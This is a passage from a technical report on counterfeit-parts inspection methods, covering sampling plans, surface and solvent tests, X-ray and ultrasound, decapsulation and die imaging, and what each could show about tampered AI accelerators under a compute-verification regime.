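Both formulas assume that the test's misses are independent from one part to the next, but with counterfeits they often aren't. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 50% because it exposes half of the methods that counterfeiters use and never exposes the other half. If one counterfeiter made all the bad parts in a lot, the test will expose either all of them or none, so the chance of detection can't exceed 50%, however many parts the laboratory tests. A larger sample can compensate for misses caused by a tired technician, but not for a test that can't detect the counterfeiter's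 method.

### What three opened parts can show

If every part in a lot contains the wrong die, the laboratory will find out from the first package it opens. A counterfeiter who buys cheap chips and prints the same label on all of them produces this kind of lot. Opening two more packages gives the laboratory spares in case it damages a die during decapsulation. It also lets the laboratory compare samples, which Curtiss-Wright requires when the dies carry no markings.

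A small sample will probably miss the fakes in a lightly mixed lot. If a lot contains 10 fakes and 990 genuine parts, opening three at random finds a fake only 3% of the time, and opening five finds one 5% of the time. For three opened parts to give a 90% chance of detection, about 54% of the lot would have to be fake.

Both plans therefore rely on the cheaper tests to detect a small number of fakes in a lot first. In this example, NASA's laboratory would X-ray all ten fakes, while Curtiss-Wright's sample of 45 would include at least one a little over a third of the time. If the fakes had the right internal layout and differed only in the circuitry on the die, X-rays would be unlikely to reveal them, and the laboratory would again rely on three or five opened parts.

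### Random and directed selection

The formulas apply only to random draws. When the sample is smaller than the lot, NASA requires it to be selected at random, and parts on a reel must be taken from along its whole length. Taking parts from the front of the reel is convenient, but a seller who expects this can put genuine parts there.

For some tests, it is better for the laboratory to choose the parts than to draw them at random. Curtiss-Wright forbids random selection for X-ray fluorescence. The technician picks parts based on the visual inspection, including at least one example of every variation found. NASA has a similar rule for destructive analysis. If X-ray images show differences in internal construction, the laboratory opens examples of the variants along with one part that represents the majority. If there are more variants than planned samples, it asks the project's engineers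 whether to open more parts.

Directed selection can greatly improve the chance of examining a fake. Suppose the ten fakes in the lot of 1,000 parts have a slightly different wire layout that shows up on X-rays. A laboratory that opens one of these odd parts is certain to examine a fake, compared with a 5% chance if it opens five parts at random.

Choosing odd-looking parts for destructive tests works only if the fakes look unusual. If the odd-looking parts are genuine ones with scratches, the laboratory will use its few destructive tests on them while a well-made fake goes untested. The laboratory also cannot estimate the share of fakes in the lot from the share among hand-picked parts. A sensible approach would be to open some randomly chosen parts and some odd-looking ones, and keep the results separate. PJLA's checklist supports this by requiring the laboratory to record whether it chose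 samples at random or because they looked anomalous.

### What would count as a lot of accelerators

An inspector in a data center could start by grouping accelerators by model, board revision, firmware version and delivery batch. Units that match on all four should be physically alike and contain the same firmware, so a difference within a group would need an explanation. Pooling the groups would cause the same confusion as mixing date codes. For example, if the manufacturer had switched to a different power component between two board revisions, an inspector examining both together might mistake the change for tampering, or dismiss real tampering as a design change.

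The model, board revision and delivery batch are more trustworthy than the firmware version because they can come from the manufacturer's shipping records, which the owner does not control. The firmware version comes from the owner or the device itself, and someone who alters the firmware can make it report any version number. The inspector would therefore have to verify the reported version.

NASA's rule about later deliveries would also be useful here. Accelerators that come back from repair should form a separate group, since they have been out of the inspector's sight.

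The more serious difficulty is that an owner would alter accelerators after delivery, so two units from the same factory batch may have quite different histories. A unit's location may matter more than its production date. A large training run needs accelerators with fast connections to each other, so altered units might well fill one hall. Suppose a site has 20 equal halls and the owner has altered every unit in one. With a perfect test, drawing 60 units at random from the whole site would reveal this about 95% of the time, while drawing three from each hall would reveal it every time.

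### Drawing accelerators by serial number

Baker proposes that inspectors pick random identifiers from the owner's declared list and that the owner then give them access to those chips. The inspections should come at short notice and at random times. Shavit adds a check that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which shows that the owner still has the chip and has not substituted another. Curtiss-Wright raises a related concern about brokers and tells buyers to make sure that the parts tested are the parts delivered.

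An owner might say that a requested unit has just left the site. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that owners can't always use this excuse. There should also be a rule for units that really are missing or broken. MIL-PRF-38535M requires manufacturers to use reserve samples in an order fixed beforehand. Inspectors could do the same, and record each missing unit as a finding. Otherwise an owner could withhold the units it had altered.

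A sample drawn from the list can't include a chip that the owner left off it. Baker therefore also proposes that inspectors count the chips in server rooms and check the identifiers of some that they select on the spot. An inspector would need to locate chips from the list in the racks, and also pick chips from the racks and check that they are on the list.

### An owner who alters only a few units

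According to Baker, random sampling is enough when a violation involves many chips and the number of compliant chips is not vastly larger. Counterfeiters usually meet this condition, because treating a whole batch the same way is cheapest. But an owner hiding a violation would rather alter as few chips as possible. If 200 accelerators out of 20,000 are altered, a perfect test on a random sample of 45 misses all the altered ones 64% of the time. If only one is altered, testing 122 has a 0.6% chance of finding it.

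The sample size must therefore be based on the smallest number of altered units that would matter. Baker assumed that a serious violation of a worldwide agreement on training would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and used a deliberately high figure of 2.5 billion for the total number of usable chips. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting such a violation, which agrees with the approximate formula.

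Shavit's sample size calculation has the same form. The bad share is the fraction of the owner's chips that took part in the forbidden run, and the sensitivity is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot of the model's weights during the monitoring period. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95%. Inspectors would need to examine about 771 chips over a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run that occupies 314 of an owner's 100,000 chips for that year.

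That number depends on the snapshots existing. If the owner had disabled them, the sensitivity would be the chance that an inspector notices the tampering, and no one has measured that chance. If it were 50%, the sample would grow to about 1,470.

Shavit also describes how several owners could each lend a small share of their chips to one run, so that an inspector who visits a single owner finds a much smaller share of chips in use for the run than expected. The proposed solution is to treat all the owners as one and sample from their combined stock. But finding a run of the same size among ten million chips would take about 77,200 inspections a year.

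Some schemes, such as planting a hidden transmitter in one server, need very few units. No random sample of practical size would reliably find that server. The inspector would need a test that is practical to run on every unit, as NASA does with X-rays, and could then send the unusual units for closer examination along with some chosen at random. Requesting attestation from every accelerator is also practical. However, Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine attestation, so the most carefully altered units might not look unusual.

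## Examining a part without opening it

A laboratory first checks a part's paperwork and outer surface. It then uses X-rays and ultrasound to see some of the inside without opening the package. Some of the surface tests leave a chip unfit for use, even though the package stays closed.

### Paperwork and packaging

The first test needs no instruments. An inspector lays the shipping documents beside the labels, the packaging and the parts, and looks for contradictions.

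ERAI (2019), a company that collects reports of suspect parts, gives the example of chips with 2013 date codes whose manufacturer stopped making them in 2000. An inspector might also find a barcode that doesn't match the number printed beside it, or two countries of origin under one lot code. Chips that face different ways on a reel are suspicious because a factory's packing machine places them all facing the same way.

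These checks do not damage the parts, and they can expose forged documents and careless recycling or remarking. They are also the easiest to defeat, because a counterfeiter can copy a certificate or reuse genuine packaging. Genuine parts sometimes fail them too. A distributor who splits a reel for a small order may repack the parts in generic packaging, which ERAI lists as a warning sign.

### The surface under magnification

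For visual inspection, NASA uses magnifications of 3 to 100 times, and Curtiss-Wright requires at least 20 times for the detailed examination. The inspector compares the part with an authentic one if possible, and otherwise with the rest of the lot.

Sanding off an old part number leaves fine scratches that run in one direction. It also wears away the top edges of the package, so the top corners have a different radius from the bottom ones. Counterfeiters often hide the scratches under a dark coating, which is called blacktopping, but the coating can run over the side or collect in the small dimples that the mold leaves in the plastic. Sometimes the old number remains faintly visible.

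A chip's metal leads can show that it was once on a circuit board. Old solder and scratches from a socket are obvious signs. A completely coated lead tip is a subtler one. Manufacturers usually cut leads after plating them, which leaves bare metal at the tip, so a coated tip suggests that someone has dipped the lead in fresh solder.

Some counterfeiters avoid leaving sanding marks by blasting the surface with fine abrasive particles. Curtiss-Wright's procedure therefore includes inspection with a scanning electron microscope, which can show particles embedded in the plastic. The evidence is less clear on ceramic or metal, which are harder. Curtiss-Wright counts the test as destructive.

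Curtiss-Wright says that visual inspection can catch a large share of counterfeits, because so many are recycled parts with reworked leads and markings. It works much less well on an overproduced chip or a clone in a well-made package. Nguyen, in *Predict the Risk. Prove the Part. A Unified Counterfeit Mitigation Strategy*, argues that visual checks and datasheet comparisons can take a lot of time and still leave low confidence, and recommends comparing parts with verified reference samples. Nguyen's company is building a database of such samples, so the recommendation is partly a sales pitch. However, NASA and Curtiss-Wright also prefer to compare against an authentic part.

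### Solvents and the scrape test

To test for remarking, a technician wets a cotton swab with three parts mineral spirits and one part alcohol and wipes it across the printing. Genuine ink should not smear. Curtiss-Wright exempts laser-marked parts because solvents don't affect the marks, so a counterfeiter with a laser engraver can avoid this test. ERAI notes that small burn holes may reveal cheap engraving.

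The test for resurfacing uses stronger chemicals. In NASA's sequence, the technician first swabs an unprinted area with acetone. The part then goes into 1-methyl-2-pyrrolidinone at 115 to 120°C for two to five minutes, and into the commercial solvent Dynasolve 750 at 105°C for 45 minutes. The three chemicals attack different kinds of coating. A black or gray residue on the swab indicates a coating, and scratches under the coating indicate sanding.

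If the chemicals remove nothing and doubts remain, the technician can scrape the surface with a craft knife, holding the blade upright and moving it in only one direction. NASA requires a video or written record of that direction. Without that record, an analyst could mistake the blade's scratches for sanding marks.

Soaking a genuine chip in solvent for too long can damage its plastic, and NASA bars the tested samples from production hardware. The chemical tests will not detect a coating that resists all the solvents, and a part that nobody has resurfaced will pass them whatever is inside it.

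Resurfacing tests would not help much with accelerators, whose packages have a metal lid or bare silicon on top. Curtiss-Wright exempts metal-lidded packages from both kinds of test because solvents remove almost any marking from metal and scraping the metal has no effect.

### Size, weight and metal finish

Sanding makes a package thinner, so a technician measures it and compares the result with the datasheet. SAE International also includes weighing in its detailed visual method. Neither measurement damages the part, and both can expose heavy sanding or the wrong package. But a thick coating can restore the lost height, and light sanding may leave the package within the manufacturer's tolerance.

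Inspectors use X-ray fluorescence to check the metal on the contacts. The instrument directs X-rays at a contact and measures the energies of the X-rays that come back, which differ by element. If the datasheet specifies pure tin but the instrument detects lead, someone has most likely coated the contacts with tin-lead solder, as might happen to a chip salvaged from an old board. When a specification calls for pure tin, NASA also checks the thickness of the tin and the barrier metal beneath it.

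X-ray fluorescence testing leaves the part intact. A counterfeiter can defeat it by replating the contacts with the right alloy, and a correct finish is no evidence that the die is correct. Curtiss-Wright treats the test as a supplement to visual inspection and rejects portable instruments as too inaccurate, which is a problem for an inspector who has to carry equipment into a data center. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by X-Ray Fluorescence Test Methods* is generally meant for loose parts or parts removed from a board. An accelerator's processor package, however, is soldered to the board by contacts on its underside.

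### X-ray images

Radiography shows the inside of the package. X-rays pass easily through plastic and silicon, while metals absorb more of them, so the image mainly shows the metal frame, wires and solder. The die barely shows, so NASA's technicians estimate its size from the visible imprint it leaves in the material that attaches it to the frame.

The analyst compares the size of the die, the shape of the frame, and the thickness and routing of the wires. Radiography can reveal a missing die, a die of the wrong size, or two kinds of chip in one lot. According to SAE International, it can also show damage from desoldering, a sign that the part is recycled. It misses counterfeits that have a die of the right size in the right frame. Overproduced chips and many factory rejects do, and a careful clone could too.

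According to CORDIS's *Seeing through circuit board counterfeit deception*, the EU-funded CHIPCHECK project set out to build a low-cost machine that would X-ray every component. Components come in reels and tubes of 1,000 to 20,000 pieces, and unpacking every piece for visual and electrical checks would cost too much.

NASA considers radiography nondestructive only if the dose stays within the manufacturer's limit. Parts that receive a higher dose can still undergo destructive tests but cannot be used in equipment.

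### Ultrasound

Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound into a part and records the echoes from its internal layers. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy (AM) Test Methods* (2016) covers frequencies typically above 10 megahertz. Ultrasound hardly crosses an air gap, so a crack or a gap between layers returns a strong echo.

The heat of desoldering can separate layers in this way, so the test helps detect recycled parts. Poor storage can do the same, so separated layers do not prove fraud. According to NASA, the test can also find the original laser-etched part number beneath a resurfaced top. It would not detect the wrong circuit in a well-preserved chip.

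The test does no damage, but the part usually sits in water during the scan because ultrasound travels poorly through air. An inspector would have to take an accelerator out of its server, remove the heat sink and wet the module. Few owners would agree to that for equipment they meant to use again.

### A remarked chip, worked through

Suppose a repair depot buys 200 microcontrollers from a broker, and the certificate, labels and date codes all agree. At 30 times magnification, an inspector finds parallel scratches near the edges of several chips and a dark film in their dimples. Mineral spirits leave the printing intact and acetone removes nothing, but a hot solvent removes a gray coating. The inspector finds more scratches under the coating, along with the last three characters of a different part number. The package is 1.31 millimeters thick, but the datasheet specifies 1.40.

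The laboratory now knows that someone removed the original marking, but it doesn't know what the chips are. They could be the right microcontroller in a cheaper temperature grade, and their X-ray images might then match those of an authentic part perfectly.

In this example, the imprint of the die is three millimeters across instead of five, and the wires follow different routes. An X-ray image alone would have been inconclusive, because manufacturers sometimes move a product to a smaller die without changing its part number. The laboratory should still ask the manufacturer whether it did so here, but a smaller die under a sanded surface that bears another part number is very unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

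### Software that inspects the images

Comparing hundreds of images is tedious, and researchers have been trying to automate it. One approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them. A network trained only on images of authentic parts reconstructs those well but reconstructs images of unfamiliar surfaces badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a part as suspect. This suits counterfeit detection because it doesn't require examples of every kind of fake.

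*FedEDAuth* (2026) reports that AutoDetect, an autoencoder by Bhure and colleagues, reached 83% accuracy on high-resolution microscope images. It did better than networks the researchers had adapted from other tasks.

Accuracy combines missed counterfeits and false alarms in one number, and for screening, the false alarms could be the bigger problem. Suppose a system correctly classifies 83% of counterfeit parts and 83% of genuine ones. In a lot of 1,000 chips with 10 counterfeits, it would flag about eight of the counterfeits and 168 genuine chips. Among 10,000 accelerators with 10 altered units, it would raise about 1,700 false alarms. It might help a technician choose which parts to examine more closely, but its result for a single part would be weak evidence.

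Anomalies are harder to find in X-ray images of components because the images have low contrast. *CXR-AD* (2025) introduced the first X-ray dataset made specifically for finding anomalies in semiconductor components, and used it to compare several leading algorithms. In this dataset, small anomalies also sit against complicated backgrounds. The faults that motivated the work are manufacturing accidents such as cavities, foreign material and missing components. A forger can choose an alteration that blends in, so good results on accidental faults would not show that the software could find deliberate alterations.

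Even so, the counterfeit-detection industry is interested in using AI to improve physical inspection. SMTA/CALCE's *Technical Program* for the June 2026 symposium included a talk on it. Better software would not shorten the imaging itself, though. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) points out that electrical measurements can screen parts faster than detailed imaging.

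### A mounted accelerator

In a working server, a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate covers the processor package and often much of the board. With the cooler in place, an inspector can see the labels, the connectors and the edges of the board. Removing the cooler requires shutting down the server, then replacing the heat-conducting material and testing the unit before it returns to service. Even with the cooler off, the package hides its solder contacts.

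With the cooler off, the inspector could compare the board with reference photographs from the manufacturer. An extra chip would stand out, and so might fresh solder around the flash memory that holds the firmware. Legitimate repairs leave similar traces, so the inspector would also need the repair records.

The counterfeit standards cover little of this kind of work. SAE International's visual method applies to microcircuits and multi-chip modules, terms that fairly describe an accelerator's processor package, but other types of part may need additional criteria. Curtiss-Wright does not authenticate finished circuit boards from other companies. It makes the boards' manufacturers responsible for keeping counterfeits out and for holding the test records.

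An inspector of AI chips could have an advantage over a parts laboratory. If someone the inspector trusted photographed and X-rayed each unit on delivery, the inspector could later compare the unit with its own earlier images, so harmless differences between units would no longer matter. Wear and repairs would still cause some differences, but far fewer than would appear in a comparison with another unit.

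### How much an X-ray scan could resolve

The heat sink would have to come off for X-rays too, since a centimeter of copper absorbs most of them. A flat image of the module would then show the solder balls, the interposer and every layer of the memory stacks overlapping. Computed tomography separates them by taking images from many angles and calculating a three-dimensional picture from those images.

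That picture is made up of small cubes called voxels. If a detector 2,000 pixels wide has to image a whole package 60 millimeters across, each voxel is about 30 micrometers wide. The sizes below are approximate and vary between products.

| Feature | Approximate size | Visible with 30-micrometer voxels? |
|---|---|---|
| Solder ball between package and board | 500 micrometers | Yes |
| Solder bump between interposer and substrate | 100 micrometers | Yes, without much detail |
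| Small bump between die and interposer | 25 micrometers | Not reliably |
| Vertical wire through the interposer or a memory die | 5–10 micrometers | No |
| Transistor | Less than 0.1 micrometers | No |

Higher magnification gives smaller voxels but covers less of the package. With one-micrometer voxels, the same detector covers a patch only two millimeters wide, and the package contains 900 such patches.

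Scan time is roughly the number of images multiplied by the exposure time for each. A scan of 1,600 images takes about 27 minutes at one second per image and 4.4 hours at ten seconds. Fine scans usually need the longer exposures, and 900 of them at 4.4 hours each would take more than five months. A realistic plan would be one coarse scan of the whole package and a few fine scans of the places where an alteration seems most likely. X-ray methods with much finer resolution generally need a small or thinned sample, and preparing one would destroy the accelerator.

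The X-ray dose is also a concern, because X-rays free electric charge inside a chip. In flash memory this can change stored data, and in an accelerator's stacked memory it can make cells lose their charge sooner. A single image normally delivers a small dose, but tomography takes hundreds or thousands, often with the part close to the X-ray source. An inspector would therefore need dose limits from the makers of both kinds of memory.

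When no limit is available, NASA has the laboratory record the tube's voltage and current and the exposure time. That may be enough for a laboratory testing its customer's parts, but an inspector has to return the accelerator in working order. The inspector should also read out the firmware before the scan, because otherwise the owner could blame the X-rays for any discrepancy found later.

Visual inspection and X-rays together could probably reveal an added component on the board, or a different model under a false label. They could also reveal a substituted die if its size, position or connections were different. They would probably miss a replacement die with the same outline and bump pattern, or a die with a few changed transistors. They would not detect rewritten firmware, because it doesn't change how the part looks in a photograph or an X-ray.

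### Labels and serial numbers

A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence that a unit is the one the inspector asked for. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants sent restricted AI servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspection in their place. They also allege that one defendant helped move serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. That defendant pleaded guilty in October, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another has pleaded not guilty and the third is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

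Switching on a few randomly chosen machines, or opening their cases to look for the accelerators, should expose replicas like these but would not expose a working server with another server's sticker on it.

False labels can also hide genuine accelerators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case in which workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on processors with those of a fake company. An owner could disguise undeclared accelerators the same way, so an inspector counting chips in a server room should identify them by their boards and packages rather than their labels.

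A number engraved on the board is harder to move than a sticker, though a forger can still copy it. The inspector could check that the sticker, the engraving and the number stored in the chip all agree, but without cryptographic proof the stored number is not much stronger evidence than the other two. Images taken at delivery would provide a separate check, because small manufacturing variations, such as the exact shapes of the solder joints, differ from board to board. Copying hundreds of these variations would be far harder than moving a sticker.

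## Opening the package and reading the die

X-rays show the outline of a die but very little of its circuit. To see the circuit, a laboratory has to remove the package around the die, a destructive step called decapsulation.

### Removing the package

The supplement that covers this work is SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Delid/Decapsulation Physical Analysis Test Methods* (2016), or AS6171/4. SAE warns against confusing it with the destructive analysis in the military standard MIL-STD-1580, which deals with quality problems. NASA uses the military techniques in its counterfeit parts plan but requires a more detailed look at the die.

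To open a plastic package, a technician photographs it and looks for cracks that could affect the process. X-ray images from above and from the side show where the die sits and which face of the package to open. An X-ray image at actual size also helps the technician choose a gasket, which confines acid to the area over the die. A machine then pumps hot nitric acid, sometimes mixed with sulfuric acid, through the gasket's opening until it dissolves the plastic there. The technician rinses the part and photographs it again.

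The acid can damage a genuine die or eat away copper wires. NASA requires the laboratory to record the settings for each part, which helps an analyst distinguish process damage from signs of fraud. Ceramic and metal packages are usually hollow, so the technician can cut or pry off the lid without acid.

In many small chips the circuit faces up, and wires run from its edges to the package. An accelerator's processor die instead sits face down on solder bumps, so removing the lid exposes only the blank back of the silicon. To read the marks on the face, a technician would have to separate the die from the interposer.

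A first inspection might use near-infrared light, which passes through silicon. A suitable camera might then photograph the die's larger features through its back without harming it. This could reveal that a chip is the wrong model, but not that the right model has been slightly altered.

### Marks on the die

NASA requires a magnification of at least 500 times. The technician looks for the manufacturer's name or logo, the die's part number, the year of the design, and the identification numbers of the masks, which are the stencils a factory uses to print each layer of the circuit. Some designers leave a small picture on the die, such as a cartoon man or a space shuttle. The technician also records the number of metal layers and the diameter and type of the bond wires that connect the die to the package.

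A manufacturer may sell one die as several products, so the number on the die often differs from the one on the package. Analysts without an authentic part for comparison therefore need a database of authentic parts or the manufacturer's help. Comparing the opened parts only with each other would expose a mixed lot but not a lot made up entirely of the same fake.

Opening the package settles most cases of substitution because the counterfeiter altered only the outside. Sanding and reprinting a package is cheap, but making a die with different marks requires a chip factory. In the earlier example of the remarked microcontrollers, the smaller die might carry another company's logo and part number. The laboratory would then know both that the labels were false and what the chips really were.

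This test misses some remarked chips. Manufacturers often make identical dies, test them, and sell the best ones as a higher grade. If someone prints a military-grade part number on a commercial-grade chip, the die will still have the correct marks. Most recycled, overproduced and rejected chips also have the correct die marks, so the laboratory has to rely on surface and electrical tests to detect them.

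### Clones and altered dies

A clone maker has access to a chip factory and can copy the marks along with the circuit. For *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods* (Richman, Azarian and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory tested authentic, remarked and cloned parts with AS6171 methods. The tests were effective on both the remarked and the cloned parts, but two of the cloned part numbers had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected.

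A die altered at the factory is harder to recognize because nearly all of it is genuine. Azarian notes that an alteration may be as small as a thinned wire or a different level of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The altered die would also have to pass the manufacturer's usual tests. An optical microscope can't separate details much smaller than about 200 nanometers, and in a modern chip the upper layers of wiring hide the transistors, so a photograph of such a die at 500 times magnification would probably look normal.

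### Recovering the design

To find changes like these, analysts have to take the circuit apart, a process covered by SAE International's *AS6171/11 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Design Recovery Test Methods* (2016). A technician removes one layer at a time by polishing or etching, and images each with a scanning electron microscope or, if the features are large enough, an optical one. Software joins the images into a map of each layer and aligns the maps. Analysts can then compare them with maps of an authentic part, or trace the transistors and wires to recover the netlist.

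An analyst can then check the netlist, a step called netlist assurance. According to Azarian, this includes four approaches, based on how information flows through the circuit and how the circuit behaves. For example, an analyst might find a path from where a secret key is stored to an outside connection that should never carry the key. This analysis can work without an authentic chip, but the analyst needs a good description of what the circuit is supposed to do.

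The committee is revising AS6171/11, the design recovery test method, so that its output can be used in netlist assurance. Das reported in April 2026 that the revision had needed no technical changes after its second ballot and was awaiting release.

### A test with 40 planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well electron microscope images reveal changes to a chip. The study used four real chips, made by processes from 90 to 28 nanometers. The nanometer figure is a label for the generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller figure means a denser circuit.

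One team planted ten changes in the design files for each chip, and another looked for them without knowing what or where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the first team altered the files because nobody could rebuild the finished chips. The chip and its file differed in ten places, as they would have if the chip had been altered. The changes involved logic cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. Four were extra cells and six were replaced cells.

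The second team milled silicon from the back of each chip, etched away more with choline hydroxide, and imaged the exposed bottom layer, where the cells are. Software lined up the images with the design file and cropped out the image of each cell. It compared each cell with another of the same type, and checked for circuitry where the file showed only filler.

| Process | Cells | Area | Changes found | False positives | Imaging time |
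|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software took another two to five hours per chip. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip, where the team found three of the six replacements. With a sample that small, the true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. On the three older chips, the team found 30 out of 30, which is still consistent with a true rate as low as 88%.

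Dust and debris caused 161 of the false positives. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expect that a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips would improve the results.

A real inspection would be harder in some ways. The images showed only the bottom layer, so the team could not have found a change to the wiring above it. The team also placed its changes at random, while a real attacker would try to hide them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the images with a method that missed none of the planted changes. It also found that some cells with different functions look alike in the images, especially at 28 nanometers.

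### X-ray images of smaller chips

X-rays can, in principle, show every layer at once without removing any. The most detailed images come from ptychography, which works without a lens because no available X-ray lens can focus finely enough. EPFL's *X-ray world record* describes how the sample moves through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that the areas lit at neighboring positions overlap. At each position a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays, and a computer works out an image that fits all the patterns. Images from many angles are then combined into a three-dimensional picture.

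In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers, compared with the previous record of about 15. The researchers had to cut out a sample less than five micrometers across, which destroyed the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours. An upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut that to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

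Researchers can image larger pieces at lower resolution. The instrument in *LamNI* imaged a volume of about 49 by 49 by 8 micrometers in a 16-nanometer chip, with a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. It can join scans to cover an area of up to 12 by 12 millimeters.

The computing can take longer than the scan. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, a piece of another 16-nanometer chip, 25 by 93 by 4 micrometers, took 12.5 hours to scan. Eight graphics processors then took 362 hours to turn the data into flat images. The paper used this slow process as the reference for a faster method based on a neural network. A network trained on ordinary chips may be risky for finding alterations, though, because it could fill gaps in the data with what a chip normally looks like.

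All three experiments used a synchrotron, a ring-shaped X-ray source typically hundreds of meters around. Laboratory instruments are much less capable. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), Fonseca, Levine and colleagues imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130-nanometer chip in ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers. Their previous detector had needed 240 hours. But they first had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometers, and 130-nanometer technology is more than 20 years old. They see no great option yet for fast, nondestructive imaging below 500 nanometers in a chip maker's own laboratory.

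According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Seeing details half the size takes 16 times as many photons.

Recent advances have mostly been demonstrated on small samples. *BeST* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing a three-dimensional object directly from X-ray scattering patterns, and its chip demonstration used one region of a thinned 40-nanometer microcontroller. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) say such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose using the regular, layered structure of chips to collect less data, which would also reduce radiation damage.

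### How long an accelerator's die would take

The die in Nvidia's H100 measures roughly 800 square millimeters and has about 80 billion transistors, made by a process of about 4 nanometers. The table estimates how long it would take to scan that area at the speed and level of detail of each published scan, with one instrument running day and night.

| Published scan | Area covered | Scan time | Time for 800 mm² |
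|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, bottom layer of a 28 nm chip | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 3.4 years |
| Ptychography of a 16 nm chip | 0.0023 mm² | 12.5 hours | 490 years |
| Ptychography at 4 nm resolution | Under 0.00002 mm² | 40 hours | At least 190,000 years |
| The same after the upgrade, in theory | Under 0.00002 mm² | 1 hour | At least 4,600 years |

Only the electron microscope is close to practical, and the 3.4-year estimate is too low. Large 28-nanometer graphics chips had about 13 million transistors per square millimeter, while this die has 100 million. Imaging its bottom layer with the same number of pixels per transistor would take about 26 years. At that rate, one microscope would cover 2.5 square millimeters in a month, or 0.3% of the die.

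Some electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once, and at full efficiency one could finish the layer in about three and a half months. But more than a dozen layers of wiring lie above it, and each would need its own scan. The memory stacks also contain several times as much silicon as the die.

False positives would also increase. If the die had five billion cells and the software's error rate were the same as on the 28-nanometer chip, it would wrongly flag about 1.2 million cells. A person spending ten seconds on each would need 3,400 hours to check them all. Better software could do much of that work, so microscope time would probably remain the bigger obstacle.

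Imaging from the back suits an accelerator because its die already lies face down, but thinning such a large die evenly would be difficult. Some newer processes also put power wiring on the back, where it covers the transistors.

### Design files and reference chips

Puschner and colleagues could compare their chips with the design files because Moos had designed the chips. An accelerator's design files are among its manufacturer's most valuable secrets. The data center's owner doesn't have them, and the manufacturer would be very reluctant to give them to a foreign inspector. The manufacturer could run the comparison itself while inspectors watched, but a government that distrusted the manufacturer would have little reason to trust its files.

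A known authentic accelerator would be much easier to obtain than the design files. The inspector could image the same regions of its die and the die under inspection, then compare the pictures. Keeping some reference units from before the agreement would help, because if the design were altered later, the old and new dies would differ. The manufacturer might also have revised the chip for good reasons, and would have to explain each difference.

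### Checking chosen regions

Since imaging a whole die is impractical, an inspector would have to choose where to look. If an alteration is small and could be anywhere on the die, a random patch of 2.5 square millimeters has a 0.3% chance of including it.

It would be better to image the circuits that the agreement depends on. These include the ones that check firmware when the chip starts, hold its identity keys, or support a mechanism such as Shavit's snapshots. They probably occupy a few square millimeters, so one microscope could image their bottom layer in a month or two. A match with the reference would be fairly good evidence that no one had added or replaced cells there. The images would not show the wiring above, or a circuit elsewhere on the die that interferes with these.

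Much of the remaining area is repetitive. An AI processor may contain more than a hundred copies of the same core, so imaging one or two could reveal a change made to all of them but would probably miss a change to a single core.

### What a few destroyed accelerators can show

A set of masks for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, and a factory prints many thousands of dies from each set. A change to the masks therefore appears in every chip made from them, and the inspector can find it in any unit. If several units are available, it makes more sense to image a different region of each than the same region of all, with some overlap in case of dust or damage.

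One laboratory could examine a few units of each die revision, and inspectors at data centers could rely on its results instead of repeating the work. They would still need evidence that the accelerators they were inspecting contained dies made from the same masks as the laboratory's samples. An infrared photograph taken through the back of the die might provide some, if the revision marks were large enough to read.

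Destructive tests are a poor way to find a change made to only a few units, because a random sample small enough to destroy would almost certainly miss them.

A data center's owner is also unlikely to alter a finished die. Engineers can edit one with a focused ion beam, but the work is slow and they have to repeat it on every chip. An owner tampering with accelerators after delivery would more likely change the board or the firmware, and even a perfect image of the processor die would not show either change.

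## Testing electrical behavior, identity and firmware

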